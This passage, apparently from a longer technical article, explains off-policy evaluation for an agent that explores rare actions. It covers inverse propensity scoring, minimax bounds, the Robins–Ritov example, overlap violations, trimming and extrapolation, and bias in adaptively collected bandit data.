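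Suppose the target policy splits its choices evenly between B, with a propensity of 0.01, and a third action, C, with a propensity of one in a million. After 10,000 rounds, the bracket is about 25 if the agent reweights both actions, 1 if it puts both in S, and 0.25 if it puts only C in S. The last option is the best, but the error is still large because the log contains almost no information about C, which the target policy chooses half the time.

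Ma and colleagues show that the best S, up to a constant factor, consists of the actions whose weight π(a)/b(a) exceeds some cutoff, and that it can be found by convex optimization. They also prove that no estimator can beat the resulting error by more than a constant factor, at any sample size. To prove this, they compare a world in which every action pays 0.5 on average with one in which each action a pays δ(a) more. They choose the δ(a) to make the target policy's values in the two worlds as different as possible while keeping the logs hard to tell apart. The solution raises the average payoff of rarely tried actions the most, by up to 0.5. The problem of choosing the δ(a) is the dual of the one that selects S, and the upper and lower bounds match because the two problems have the same optimal value.

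If B is the only action of interest, the bracket is 1 when S includes B and 1/(np) when it doesn't. The smaller value is the bound from the two worlds again, and it changes from 1 to 1/(np) once the expected number of trials, np, exceeds one.

Ma and colleagues remark that the agent might as well ignore the data for actions in S, because replacing those actions' averages with zero still gives an error within a constant factor of the best possible. This is similar to clipping, but it drops the large weights instead of capping them.

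The constant matters when the agent is near the boundary. An agent that always guesses 0.5 for B's value has a worst-case error of 0.5. If it instead shrinks its average towards 0.5, it can reduce the typical error to about 0.35 with one expected trial, but only to 0.498 with 0.01 expected trials.

The cutoff also depends on how widely the target policy spreads its choices. Suppose it picks evenly among s rare actions, each with propensity p. Reweighting them all gives a variance term of 1/(snp), and ignoring them all gives 1. The cutoff is therefore set by snp, the expected total number of trials of these actions. With 1,000 such actions, each tried 0.5 times in expectation, the agent has about 500 trials in total and can estimate the policy's value quite well, although it knows very little about any single action.

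### The large-sample bound

Li and colleagues had published a lower bound in 2014 that takes the noise in each action's rewards into account. For B alone, with reward variance σ², their bound on the worst-case squared error is

(1/4) × max( probability of no trials, σ²/(np) ).

With 100 expected trials and σ² = 0.25, this rules out typical errors below 0.025, a stronger bound than the 0.011 above. They also show that in very large samples the limit is σ²/(np), without the factor of 1/4, and that the plain average reaches it.

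They state the bound for every sample size, but Ma and colleagues say that it applies only to large ones. A simple check supports Ma and colleagues. With σ² = 0.25 and an expected 0.1 trials, the formula gives a squared error of at least 0.625, yet an agent that always guesses 0.5 never has a squared error above 0.25. The problem seems to be in the proof, which uses six worlds with evenly spaced mean rewards. When trials are few, the spacing has to be so wide that the means don't all fit between 0 and 1. For B, they fit once the expected number of trials reaches about seven. The part of the bound that concerns logs with no trials holds at any sample size.

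### What an agent gains by knowing its propensities

For a single rare action, knowing the propensity hardly matters, because the plain average doesn't use it and still has an error within a constant factor of the best possible.

The propensities matter much more when the target policy covers many rare actions. In an example from Li and colleagues, here with 1,001 actions, the behaviour policy and the target policy both choose uniformly at random, every action always gives a reward of 1, and the log has 500 rounds. The agent leaves about 61% of the actions untried. Taking plain averages and counting untried actions as 0 gives an estimate of about 0.39 for the target policy's value, while inverse propensity scoring gives exactly 1, because every weight is 1. The squared error of the plain averages is at least 184 times the minimax risk for noise-free rewards.

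Filling the gaps with the average of the tried actions would solve this example, but it goes wrong if the agent tends to try higher-reward actions more often. To measure how much any such repair could achieve, Ma and colleagues use what they call the competitive ratio, which is the error of an estimator without the propensities divided by the minimax risk for estimators that have them. Worst-case error alone would be useless here, because if the behaviour policy never takes the relevant actions, no estimator does better than one that always answers zero.

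For a target policy spread over s actions, plain averages have a competitive ratio of at most a constant times s. Ma and colleagues also show that when the target policy picks evenly among s of k actions, no estimator can guarantee a ratio below about s/log k, provided the data contain at least about k/log k logged rounds. Discarding the propensities can therefore greatly increase the error for policies over many rare actions.

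An agent might know only that it tries every action with at least some probability ν. If nν, the expected number of trials of the rarest action, is at least about log k, plain averages are again within a constant factor of the best. With 1,000 actions, log k is about 7. If nν is below about 1/log k, or 0.14 trials, no estimator can guarantee more than a constant error in the worst case. (These thresholds leave out constants.)

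Between the two thresholds, the agent can reduce the bias by adjusting the rewards of actions it has tried only a few times. In a simple version, it doubles the reward of every action tried exactly once, to compensate for the untried ones. If an action's number of trials follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, plain averages underestimate its value by a fraction e^(−λ), the probability that the agent never tries it. Doubling changes this fraction to (1 − λ)e^(−λ). The underestimate falls from 37% to zero at λ = 1 and from 61% to 30% at λ = 0.5, but at λ = 2 the doubling overcorrects by 14%.

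Ma and colleagues use Chebyshev polynomials to choose multipliers for actions tried once, twice and so on, so that the bias stays small for every propensity from ν up to a cutoff. They prove that this method is optimal only for target policies spread over many actions, and in a version of the problem where the number of rounds is random. The method doesn't help an agent that wants to know the value of B alone.

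### The Robins–Ritov example

Situations can cause the same problem as actions, because an agent that meets a new situation in every round has at most one trial of B in each, however long its log. In 1997 James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov built an example on this that became standard in arguments about Bayesian statistics.

*Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) describes a version with 1,000 rounds and situations of 100,000 numbers each. In each round, a biased coin flip determines whether the statistician sees the outcome, which is 0 or 1. The statistician knows the coin's bias in every situation, which is always at least some δ > 0. The goal is to estimate the average outcome over all situations. For the exploring agent, the outcome is B's reward and the coin's bias is B's propensity.

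Inverse propensity scoring is unbiased here, and its error shrinks at a rate of 1/√n however complicated the relation between situation and reward. Robins and Wasserman also give a 95% confidence interval that is valid at any sample size. That interval is useless to the agent with 10,000 rounds and a propensity of 0.01, because it extends 1.36 either side of the estimate and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The usual approximate interval, based on the standard error of 0.07, is about a tenth as wide.

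A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible reward functions, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the log under each of them. The known propensities contribute the same factor to the likelihood for every reward function, so they cancel. They therefore don't affect the Bayesian's conclusions from a given log unless the prior depends on them.

Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2012), in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, give a short proof that this can be fatal. Divide the situations into so many small cells that no two rounds fall in the same one. In half of each cell the propensity is 3/4, in the other half it is 1/4, and which half is which varies irregularly from cell to cell. Now compare two worlds:

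- B's mean reward is 5/8 everywhere.
- B's mean reward equals its propensity, so it is 3/4 in one half of each cell and 1/4 in the other, and 1/2 overall.

In the second world, three quarters of the trials come from the high-propensity halves, so the average reward per trial is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8, the same as in the first. The two worlds therefore can't be told apart without using the propensities. Grouping the trials by propensity distinguishes them, because in the second world trials at propensity 3/4 average 0.75 and trials at propensity 1/4 average 0.25. Weighting these trials by 4/3 and 4, respectively, gives the correct value of 1/2. Propensities of 0.015 and 0.005 would give the same averages, so rarity doesn't cause the ambiguity.

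Robins and Ritov proved that no estimator is uniformly consistent when the propensities are unknown. Uniform consistency means that a long enough log guarantees a given accuracy whatever the true reward function is. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) draws the consequence for Bayesians that a method that gives the same answer with or without the propensities must fail even when it is given them.

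Bayesians have several replies. The economist Christopher Sims, whose argument Robins and Wasserman were answering, pointed out that the reward function might be smooth. Similar situations would then have similar rewards, and the agent could learn about one from another. Ritov and colleagues agree that with enough smoothness a Bayesian does better than inverse propensity scoring. Robins and Wasserman object that with 100,000 dimensions, the function would have to be so smooth that assuming this introduces a large bias.

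A Bayesian can also reintroduce the propensities. Sims suggested modelling only the rewards divided by their propensities, with zeros for the rounds where B was not tried. Harmeling and Toussaint (2007), in *Bayesian Estimators for Robins-Ritov's Problem*, extended the model of how the data arise and obtained estimators very similar to Horvitz–Thompson. Ritov and colleagues constructed a prior that ties B's value in each situation to its propensity there. This prior estimates the overall average well but fails for other quantities, such as B's average value where the propensity is high. Robins and Wasserman call such methods "frequentist pursuit" and ask why anyone who wants the usual estimator's guarantees would not just use that estimator.

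*On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) keeps the prior unchanged but changes how the Bayesian uses the updated beliefs about rewards. The Bayesian now uses them to predict the average of imagined new samples drawn with the known coins. Up to a small correction, this prediction is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, though by the post's own account the estimate is far easier to derive without Bayesian methods.

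A commenter on the forum post *the trouble with bayes draft* questions the demand for a guarantee that holds for every reward function, comparing it to playing against an opponent who sees the propensities and then hides the bad outcomes where the agent seldom looks. The commenter argues that a Bayesian who expects such an opponent should have a prior that depends on the propensities, and otherwise has no reason to worry. Another participant replies that the problem is common in practice and arises without an opponent, and that frequentists aren't the only ones who want a decent answer from a reasonable amount of data.

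Ritov and colleagues partly support both sides. They prove that if an estimator with a uniform guarantee exists, the Bayesian estimate converges equally fast on a set of reward functions to which the prior gives probability 1. The Bayesian estimate can therefore fail only on reward functions that the prior rules out. But the prior can rule out a large set of functions, and a prior chosen for convenience gives little reason to believe that the true function is not among them. They also show that two irregular functions drawn independently can be strongly correlated by chance, so believing that rewards and propensities are unrelated does not make it safe to ignore the propensities.

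If an exploring agent tries B with propensity 0.01 in every situation, the trials are a fair sample of situations, and a Bayesian with a suitable prior has no difficulty. Robins and Wasserman mention such a result for a constant propensity of 1/2. If the agent instead explores B more in situations where B looks promising, and its guesses are better than chance, it creates the harmful correlation between propensity and outcome. It should then record its propensities and use them in its estimates.

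### Sequences of actions

So far each reward has depended on a single action. Suppose instead that an episode has three steps, and the agent must estimate what it would earn by taking B at all three. If it takes B with probability 0.01 at each step, independently, it will take B at all three in one episode out of a million on average. The weight for such an episode is 100 × 100 × 100.

Li and colleagues extend their bounds to episodes by treating each complete sequence of situations and actions as a single action. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With ten possible situations, two actions and three steps, their formula gives 80,000 sequences. They note that in some cases exponential growth in the error is unavoidable.

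Doina Precup, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed a partial remedy in 2000, in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*. Since an action cannot affect rewards that came before it, each reward needs only the weights of the actions up to that point. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights at the three steps, the contribution of an episode changes from

w₁w₂w₃ (R₁ + R₂ + R₃)

to

w₁R₁ + w₁w₂R₂ + w₁w₂w₃R₃.

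Both versions are unbiased. In 10,000 episodes, the agent can now expect 100 useful observations of the first reward and one of the second, but still only 0.01 of the third. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as in a game that the agent wins or loses, the change makes no difference.

Nan Jiang and Lihong Li added a model in 2016 by extending the doubly robust estimator to sequences. Their estimator works backwards from the last step, correcting the model's prediction of all remaining reward. As with single actions, the weights still multiply some noise even when the model is perfect, and in sequences that noise includes randomness in what happens next. Jiang and Li also proved a lower bound on variance for problems in which every history leads to a different state. No unbiased estimator for these problems has lower variance than theirs has with a perfect model, so the products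 of weights are inherent to the problem.

However, episodes with different histories often reach the same state, and an estimator can then pool them. In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018), Qiang Liu and colleagues use this to replace the product of all earlier weights with a single ratio, which compares how often the target policy and the behaviour policy visit the current state in the long run.

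Suppose the only thing that matters about the past is whether the previous action was B. This is the case 1% of the time under the behaviour policy and always under the target policy. The state ratio is then 100 and the weight for the current action is another 100, so one step in 10,000 is useful, regardless of the episode's length. For a combination lock that opens only after three Bs in a row, the state has to count the Bs so far. The agent reaches the last stage only by pressing B twice, so the useful fraction is again one in a million.

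State-based weighting requires the recorded state to contain everything about the past that affects the future. If it leaves something out, the estimate can be wrong however much data the agent has. The behaviour policy must also visit every state that the target policy visits. An agent can look up its own propensities, but it usually has to estimate the state ratios from the same log, which introduces further errors.

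An agent that controls its own exploration can avoid much of the difficulty by randomizing once per episode instead of at every step. If it takes B at all three steps with probability 0.01, and otherwise takes A throughout, it uses B as often on average as before. But 10,000 episodes now contain about 100 complete trials of "always B" instead of an expected 0.01. The agent still learns nothing about sequences that mix A and B.

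## Theorems on situations where an action was never tried

An agent can try B many times and still never try it in certain situations. Suppose the agent with 10,000 rounds stops exploring in 5% of situations, perhaps because mistakes there would be serious, and explores slightly more elsewhere, so that its average exploration rate stays at 2%. It still tries B about 100 times, but neither that count nor the average rate shows that it has no data on B in 5% of situations.

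*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) calls this a structural violation of overlap. In a practical violation, by contrast, the propensity is above zero but so small that a log may contain few trials of the action or none. A long enough log will fix a practical violation but not a structural one.

### The width of the gap

Let q be the share of situations in which the agent never tries B. Let m be B's mean reward in the other situations and u its mean reward in the untried ones. Then

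V(always B) = (1 − q) m + q u.

The log reveals m ever more precisely, but all the agent knows about u is that it lies between 0 and 1. Putting in these two extremes gives

(1 − q) m ≤ V(always B) ≤ (1 − q) m + q.

With q = 0.05 and m = 0.55, the value of "always B" lies between 0.5225 and 0.5725. Without a further assumption, this interval stays 0.05 wide however long the log is, because the two extremes produce exactly the same log. No estimator can therefore guarantee an error below 0.025.

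Charles Manski and James Robins independently derived the first bounds of this kind around 1990. As Susmann and colleagues explain, the original bounds assumed even less, since they allowed for hidden differences between the cases that received a treatment and those that didn't. If the exploring agent used them, it would be ignoring the fact that a coin chose its trials. It would have to treat B's reward as unknown in every round where it took A, so the interval for B would be 0.99 wide. The interval for the difference between B and A would always include zero, so it could never show which action is better.

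Tossing the coin gives the agent data on the missing rewards, so they remain unknown only in the 5% of situations where it never tosses the coin. The data can still be enough to choose between A and B. If A is worth 0.50, B is better even if it earns no reward in the untried situations, as long as they make up less than about 9% of the total.

In a short log, sampling error is larger than the gap. If B's rewards are 0 or 1 at about even odds, 100 trials give a 95% interval about 0.19 wide, and the gap widens it by 0.05. The gap exceeds the sampling error after about 1,400 trials, or 140,000 rounds.

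An agent that has kept its exploration rule can look up the situations where it never tries B. If it has only the propensities of the actions it took, it can check the average weight in its log. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that this average has an expected value of 1 minus the probability that the target policy takes an action the behaviour policy never takes in that situation. Here the expected value is 0.95. But the average is noisy for a rare action, and after 10,000 rounds its standard error is about 0.09, so the agent can't tell 0.95 from 1. Measuring the expected value to within 0.02 takes about 860,000 rounds.

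### Inverse propensity scoring with missing situations

Sachdeva and colleagues also give the bias of inverse propensity scoring (IPS) as minus the expected reward that the target policy would get from untried actions. For "always B", the bias is −qu. IPS in effect counts B's reward as 0 wherever the agent never tried it, so with a long log it converges to the lower end of the interval, 0.5225. Which end it converges to depends on an arbitrary choice of reward scale. If the agent recorded the same rewards as losses between −1 and 0, a missing reward would still count as 0, but that would now be the best possible outcome, and IPS would converge to the upper end. Self-normalised IPS converges to 0.55, because it assumes that B does as well in the untried situations as in the others.

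The bias is more dangerous when the agent searches for the best policy, because the search may favour policies whose faults lie in untried situations. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example in which rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy is worth −0.1, and a bad one is worth −0.7 and takes untried actions 60% of the time. If each of those actions earns −1, they account for −0.6 of the bad policy's value. IPS leaves them out and estimates the bad policy's value as −0.1, the same as the good one's, and no amount of data would separate the two. They prove that the loss from such a mistake can be as large as the range of rewards times the largest probability with which any candidate policy takes untried actions. For an agent choosing between "always A" and "always B", that product is 0.05.

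They consider three responses:

- **Restrict the actions.** The agent rules out B wherever it has never tried it. It needs a substitute there, and A is the obvious one. The log can then give an unbiased estimate of "B where tried, A elsewhere", because the agent has plenty of trials of A. The price is that it will never discover that B is the better action in the remaining 5%. It must also check its old exploration rule before every choice, which becomes expensive once it has changed the rule many times.
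- **Extrapolate the rewards.** The agent fills in a guess for B in the untried situations. If the guess is 0.2 too high on average, the estimate for "always B" is 0.01 too high. The most cautious guess is the lowest possible reward, which gives the same result as IPS when that reward is 0. The doubly robust estimator fills in its model's prediction automatically. Its usual protection fails here, because there are no trials of B with which to correct the model, so even an agent that knows its propensities exactly has to trust it.
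- **Restrict the policies.** The agent considers only policies that take untried actions with a total probability of at most κ, which limits the bias to κ times the largest possible reward or loss. With κ = 0.02, it may consider taking B in two fifths of the untried situations.

Sachdeva and colleagues recommend restricting the policies, partly because of their experiments and partly because the method needs neither a reward model nor the old exploration rule. That is sensible for an agent looking for a good policy, but it doesn't help one that wants to know what "always B" is worth, because the restriction only determines whether "always B" may be considered.

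### When propensities come close to zero

When an agent explores at a fixed rate, B's propensity is 0.01 in every situation. Many agents instead try B less often the worse it looks, so its propensity can get arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. Susmann and colleagues study a standard model of this case, in which the share of situations with a propensity below t is proportional to t^(γ−1). The smaller γ is, the more situations have a propensity close to zero.

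The variance of IPS depends on the average of 1/p over situations. In this model, that average is proportional to the integral of t^(γ−3) from 0 to 1, which is finite only if γ > 2. If B's propensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then γ = 2 and the variance is infinite, even though the agent takes B half the time.

IPS is still unbiased, but a few very large weights dominate its error. The chance that a round yields a trial with a weight above w is proportional to w^(−γ), so the largest weight in n rounds grows like n^(1/γ). IPS averages over all n rounds, so this one trial moves the estimate by about n^(1/γ−1). With γ = 1.5, the error shrinks like n^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many rounds instead of the usual four.

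*A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (Ma, Huang and Namkoong, 2025) summarises two earlier results on such cases. Khan and Tamer (2010) showed that estimators can converge more slowly than the usual 1/√n rate. Ma and Wang (2020) showed that the IPS estimate need not be normally distributed even in very large samples, so the usual 95% interval may not contain the true value 95% of the time.

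Extra data can make the usual intervals wider on average. Susmann and colleagues simulated a treatment that 5% of people almost never receive and another 5% almost always receive. As the sample grew from 100 to 1,000 people, the average width of the doubly robust 95% interval rose from 0.52 to 0.90, while the median width fell from 0.41 to 0.19. The average rose because a larger sample is more likely to include someone with a huge weight, which can make the interval too wide to be useful.

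### Accepting a wider answer

Susmann and colleagues propose treating an action as untried wherever its propensity is at or below a cutoff c, even if the log contains a few trials there. This widens the bounds by the share of situations at or below the cutoff, but it removes the largest weights.

Suppose the agent chooses B with probability 0.01 in 95% of situations and 0.00001 in the other 5%, and B's reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After 10,000 rounds, IPS has a standard error of about 0.50, so its 95% interval is about 2 wide, twice the range of possible values. If the agent sets aside the 5%, the standard error falls to 0.07 and the interval is about 0.32 wide, including 0.05 for the situations it set aside.

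In the model with γ, the gap is about c^(γ−1) and the sampling error is at most about 1/√(nc). Choosing c to balance the two gives a total width that shrinks like n^(−(γ−1)/(2γ−1)). For γ = 3 this is n^(−0.4), slower than the n^(−0.5) of an ordinary interval, so the ordinary interval is shorter in a long enough log. But the ordinary interval's width is also proportional to 1/√(γ−2), which grows without limit as γ approaches 2. Susmann and colleagues prove that for any length of log, their interval is shorter for some values of γ just above 2. Below 2, no standard estimator of the exact effect reaches the usual rate, but a smoothed version of the bounds still does. If every propensity stays above some fixed level and all the cutoffs are low enough, the two intervals agree in large samples.

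The agent can choose a cutoff by trying many and keeping the narrowest interval, provided it widens them all slightly to allow for the selection. With 162 combinations of cutoff and smoothing, the usual multiplier of 1.96 rose to about 2.1. Researchers smooth the cutoff because they normally have to estimate propensities, but an agent that knows its own can use a sharp cutoff.

In the simulation above, the average width of the new intervals fell from 0.51 with 100 people to 0.19 with 1,000. With 1,000 people, the new intervals detected the true effect of 0.23 in nearly every sample, while the doubly robust interval detected it in 57%. With 100 people, however, the doubly robust interval detected it more often, in 51% of samples compared with 34% for the new intervals.

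The method also gave a usable answer on records of 5,735 hospital patients, some of whom had a catheter inserted into the right side of the heart within a day of admission. The doubly robust interval for the catheter's effect on 30-day survival covered every possible value, from −1 to 1. The bounds put the effect at a reduction of between 3 and 10 percentage points.

### Changing the population

Another response is trimming, which drops every situation where the propensity is too close to 0 or 1 and estimates the effect only in the situations that remain. Clipping is still a way to estimate the effect across all the original situations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, stress this difference because researchers who trim their data can easily present the result as an effect for everyone.

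Overlap weighting is a gradual form of trimming. It weights each treated person by the probability of not receiving the treatment, and each untreated person by the probability of receiving it. A situation with propensity p counts in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero where p is 0 or 1. *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved, and When to Use* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gives the smallest large-sample variance among weighting methods of its kind. The paper also argues that overlap weighting suits medicine, because doctors most need evidence about patients who could reasonably receive either treatment.

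That argument doesn't carry over well to an agent evaluating a rare action. When p is small, the weight 1 − p on each trial of B is close to 1, so overlap weighting nearly reproduces the plain average of the trials. In the earlier example with propensities of 0.1 and 0.01, it estimates B's value at 0.74, although "always B" is worth 0.5. The estimate is correct for a different population, made up mostly of situations where the agent explored B more.

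More data makes this mismatch more visible. Orihara, Komukai and Li (2026), in *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap via Polynomial Approximation*, simulated a treatment with an average effect of 0.75 in the full population. With 500 people, 65% of the 95% intervals from overlap weighting contained that value. With 2,000 people, only 10.5% did, because the intervals had narrowed around the effect in a different population. Liu and colleagues simulated poor overlap too, and found coverage near 95% for overlap weighting and trimming when the propensity model was correct. The results are consistent because Liu and colleagues compared each method with the effect in the population it targets.

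Liu and colleagues advise choosing the question first and changing the population only if overlap requires it. Under a structural violation, they see no way to estimate the original effect by weighting, so the researcher has to redefine the population. Susmann and colleagues object that this abandons the original question when bounds could still give a partial answer. Which approach suits the exploring agent depends on the choice it faces. If it must use the same action everywhere, it needs the value for all situations, so bounds are appropriate. If it can choose separately in each situation, trimming provides the estimates it needs where it has tried B, and it can keep taking A elsewhere.

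### Assuming that similar situations have similar rewards

To narrow its answer about the full population, the agent has to assume something that connects the untried situations to the ones it knows. The most common assumption is smoothness, which here means that B's value at distance d from a well-explored situation differs from its value there by at most L × d.

Suppose situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, the agent never tries B above 0.95, and B is worth 0.55 everywhere below that. If L is 2, the width of the interval for "always B" shrinks from 0.05 to 0.005. But the agent has no data on B above 0.95, so it can't confirm that L is 2 there.

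Ma, Huang and Namkoong therefore ask the analyst to find out how large L would have to be to overturn the conclusion, rather than to commit to a value of L. If A is worth 0.53 in this example, B remains the better action unless L exceeds about 20. B's value would have to fall from 0.55 to zero within the first 3% of the line beyond the boundary. Someone who knows the situations can judge whether such a drop is plausible.

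Their method uses ordinary intervals where overlap is good and worst-case bounds over all sufficiently smooth functions where it isn't. They show that the bounds in effect fill in each missing outcome from nearby cases that did receive the treatment. They suggest realistic values of L by looking at how steeply a fitted model varies where overlap is good. In an invented example, the interval was reliable when they set L at the 95th percentile of these slopes. They also tested the method on 539 people from a randomised experiment on bonuses for finding work, resampled so that some had propensities as low as 0.005. As overlap worsened, the intervals from trimming missed the true effect. With L at the 80th percentile, the bounds for the trimmed part contained the true effect for that part.

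This calibration assumes that B's value varies no more sharply in the poorly explored situations than in the others. That assumption may fail if the agent switched exploration off in those situations because they looked dangerous.

### Extrapolating from one population to another

Orihara and colleagues extrapolate from overlap-weighted estimates to the full population. They weight each situation by (p(1 − p))^β. Setting β to 1 gives overlap weighting, and setting it to 0 gives the full population. They compute 50 estimates with β well above 0, where estimates are stable, then fit a polynomial to them and take its value at β = 0.

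Their main theorem is that if the polynomial describes the relation exactly, the result converges to the full-population effect at the usual rate and is approximately normal. Its variance depends only on the stable estimates, so the method can work even where the variance of IPS is infinite. They acknowledge that the relation isn't exactly polynomial in general, but show that the resulting error only needs to shrink faster than 1/√n.

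The table gives results from their simulation with limited overlap. Coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained the full-population effect of 0.75.

| Method | Bias, 2,000 people | Standard error, 2,000 people | Coverage, 500 people | Coverage, 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS (self-normalised) | 0.190 | 0.789 | 50.9% | 65.3% |
| Trimming | 0.416 | 0.135 | 63.2% | 12.8% |
| Overlap weighting | 0.367 | 0.113 | 64.9% | 10.5% |
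| Ma and Wang's bias correction | 0.351 | 0.498 | 90.9% | 85.7% |
| Polynomial extrapolation | 0.088 | 0.427 | 93.8% | 92.2% |

Extrapolation clearly does best here, but its advantage is smaller when the methods can also use a correct model of the outcomes. With such a model and 2,000 people, the ordinary doubly robust estimator reached 88.4% coverage and the extrapolated version reached 91.0%.

The degree of the polynomial can also affect the estimate. Orihara and colleagues analysed lung capacity in 439 children and teenagers, 65 of whom smoked. A straight line gave an effect of −0.08 litres and a polynomial of degree four gave −0.20, compared with −0.18 for IPS. Nearly all the intervals, including these three, contained zero.

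Polynomial extrapolation doesn't help with a structural violation. If p is exactly zero in 5% of situations, their weight is zero for every β above 0 and jumps to 1 at β = 0. The stable estimates contain no information about those situations, so the polynomial only extrapolates the result from the other 95%. Orihara and colleagues removed all children under nine before starting their analysis because none of those children smoked.

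### Borrowing from similar actions

In some situations, the agent may never have tried B but may have tried a very similar action. The feature-based weighting that Saito and Joachims proposed in 2022, and that Shimizu and Forastiere later extended, can use those trials. For example, a news site that never shows headline B to a certain kind of visitor might still show them another headline about the same story. If the story is the only feature, clicks on the other headline count as evidence about B.

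This works even under a structural violation, because overlap now only has to hold for features. The behaviour policy must sometimes produce every combination of features that the target policy would produce in the same situation. The features must still capture everything that affects the reward, so the headline's wording must not affect it. If it does, and B would earn 0.1 more than the other headline among the 5% of visitors who never see B, the estimate for "always B" is 0.005 too low.

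Adding the wording to the features would remove that error, but then the two headlines would no longer match, and the site would again have no evidence about B for those visitors. More detailed features make it easier to believe that nothing outside them matters, but harder to find a similar action in the log.

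## Theorems on exploration that fades as the agent learns

Bandit algorithms try to maximize reward while they learn, so they take an action less often the worse it has done so far. The agent's propensities therefore depend on its own past results. This biases the simple average of an action's rewards and leaves the agent with very few trials of the actions it has come to regard as inferior.

### Why a dropped action looks worse than it is

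Suppose the agent tries B once and tries it a second time only if the first trial earned a reward. B's reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Half the time the first trial fails, and B's recorded average stays at 0. A quarter of the time both trials succeed and the average is 1, and in the remaining quarter it is 0.5. The expected average is therefore 0.375, although B's true mean reward is 0.5. More generally, if B's reward is 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, the expected average is below μ by μ(1 − μ)/2.

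After an unlucky start, an algorithm may stop trying an action and leave its average too low, whereas later trials correct a lucky start. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that, under two conditions, the expected average of every action is at most its true mean, with equality only if the action's rewards do not affect how often the algorithm tries it. The first condition is that a better record never makes the algorithm less likely to take an action, if the number of trials and everything else stay the same. The second is that when the algorithm passes over an action, that action's rewards do not affect which of the others it takes. With only two actions, the first condition is enough. Common algorithms meet both, including the greedy one, which always takes the action with the highest average so far, and its variant with a fixed exploration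 rate.

The average for the best action is biased too. In an example from Nie and colleagues, the agent tries A and B once each and gives a third trial to whichever did better, or to A if they tie. If A is worth 0.50 and B 0.55, A's average is too low by 0.069 in expectation and B's by 0.062. In their simulations of the greedy algorithm, the best action's bias never went away, because greedy agents sometimes abandon the best action after a few bad results. The bias soon disappeared under an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which favors actions with few trials.

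The bias arises because each run divides its rewards from B by its own number of trials of B, which is smallest when the rewards were bad. In the two-trial example, the agent collects 0.75 in rewards from 1.5 trials on average, and dividing these averages gives the correct value of 0.5. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) divides by the number of rounds, so it stays unbiased as long as B's propensity never reaches zero. An agent with a fixed exploration rate can also average the rewards from its exploration rounds alone, since the number of these rounds doesn't depend on the rewards, but this discards the trials of B that it chose because B looked good.

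IPS has a different problem. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with two identical actions, A and B, whose rewards have mean 0 and variance 1. The agent chooses evenly between them for the first half of the rounds. In the second half, 90% of the time, it takes whichever action is ahead. The rounds' contributions to the variance of B's IPS estimate add up to about 1.6/n if B is ahead and 6/n if B is behind, so the estimate follows a mixture of a narrow and a wide bell curve. The problem persists in long experiments, and was obvious in simulations with a million rounds. The usual 95% interval assumes a single bell curve, so it isn't justified here.

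### The logarithmic rate

If B is worth Δ less than A, every trial of B adds Δ to the agent's regret, so an algorithm that earns well has to ration these trials. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, worked out how far the rationing can go. They consider algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any power of n, whatever the actions are worth. In the long run, such an algorithm must try each inferior action at least about

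log(n) / I

times on average, where I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rewards of that action and those of the best one. For rewards of 0 or 1, with mean b for the inferior action and a for the best,

I = b log(b/a) + (1 − b) log((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

The proof compares the real world with a second world in which B is slightly better than A. The algorithm has to take B nearly always in the second world, so a log with few trials of B has a probability of roughly 1/n or less there. A typical log with m trials of B is at most about e^(mI) times as probable in the real world as in the second. If m is below log(n)/I, that factor is less than n, so the log is improbable in the real world too. Lai and Robbins also construct algorithms that achieve the bound.

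If A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.5, then I is about 0.51. An efficient algorithm then tries B about 27 times in a million rounds, which gives its estimate of B's value a standard error of about 0.10. In a trillion rounds, it tries B about 54 times. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials, which requires n⁴ rounds instead of n, or 10²⁴ instead of a million.

If A is worth only 0.55, I falls to about 0.005 and the agent tries B about 2,750 times in a million rounds. The standard error is then just under 0.01. In both cases, the standard error is roughly a fifth to a quarter of the gap between the actions, so an efficient learner finds out that B is worse but has only a rough idea of how much worse.

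### Exploring with probability 1/t

If the agent takes B with probability 1/t in round t and A otherwise, the expected number of trials of B grows logarithmically. After n rounds it is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about 14.4 for a million rounds. The schedule does not depend on the rewards, so the plain average of B's observed rewards is an unbiased estimate of its mean. With 14 trials of a reward that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the standard error of that average is about 0.13.

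IPS does much worse. It multiplies a reward from round t by t, so that round contributes a variance of E[R²]t − μ². Adding these up and dividing by n² gives

Var(IPS) = E[R²](n + 1)/(2n) − μ²/n,

which tends to E[R²]/2. In the example this is 0.25, so the standard error stays at 0.5 however long the agent goes on.

The last trial of B shows what goes wrong. The probability that the agent doesn't take B at all after round m is

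m/(m + 1) × (m + 1)/(m + 2) × … × (n − 1)/n = m/n.

The last trial is therefore equally likely to fall in any round. If it earns a reward, it adds its round number divided by n to the estimate. This amount can be anything from just above 0 to 1, and no amount of earlier data compensates for that variation.

The remedy is to give each round a weight equal to its propensity p(t). The weighted average of the IPS contributions is then

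Σ p(t) × [I(t) R(t)/p(t)] / Σ p(t) = Σ I(t) R(t) / Σ p(t),

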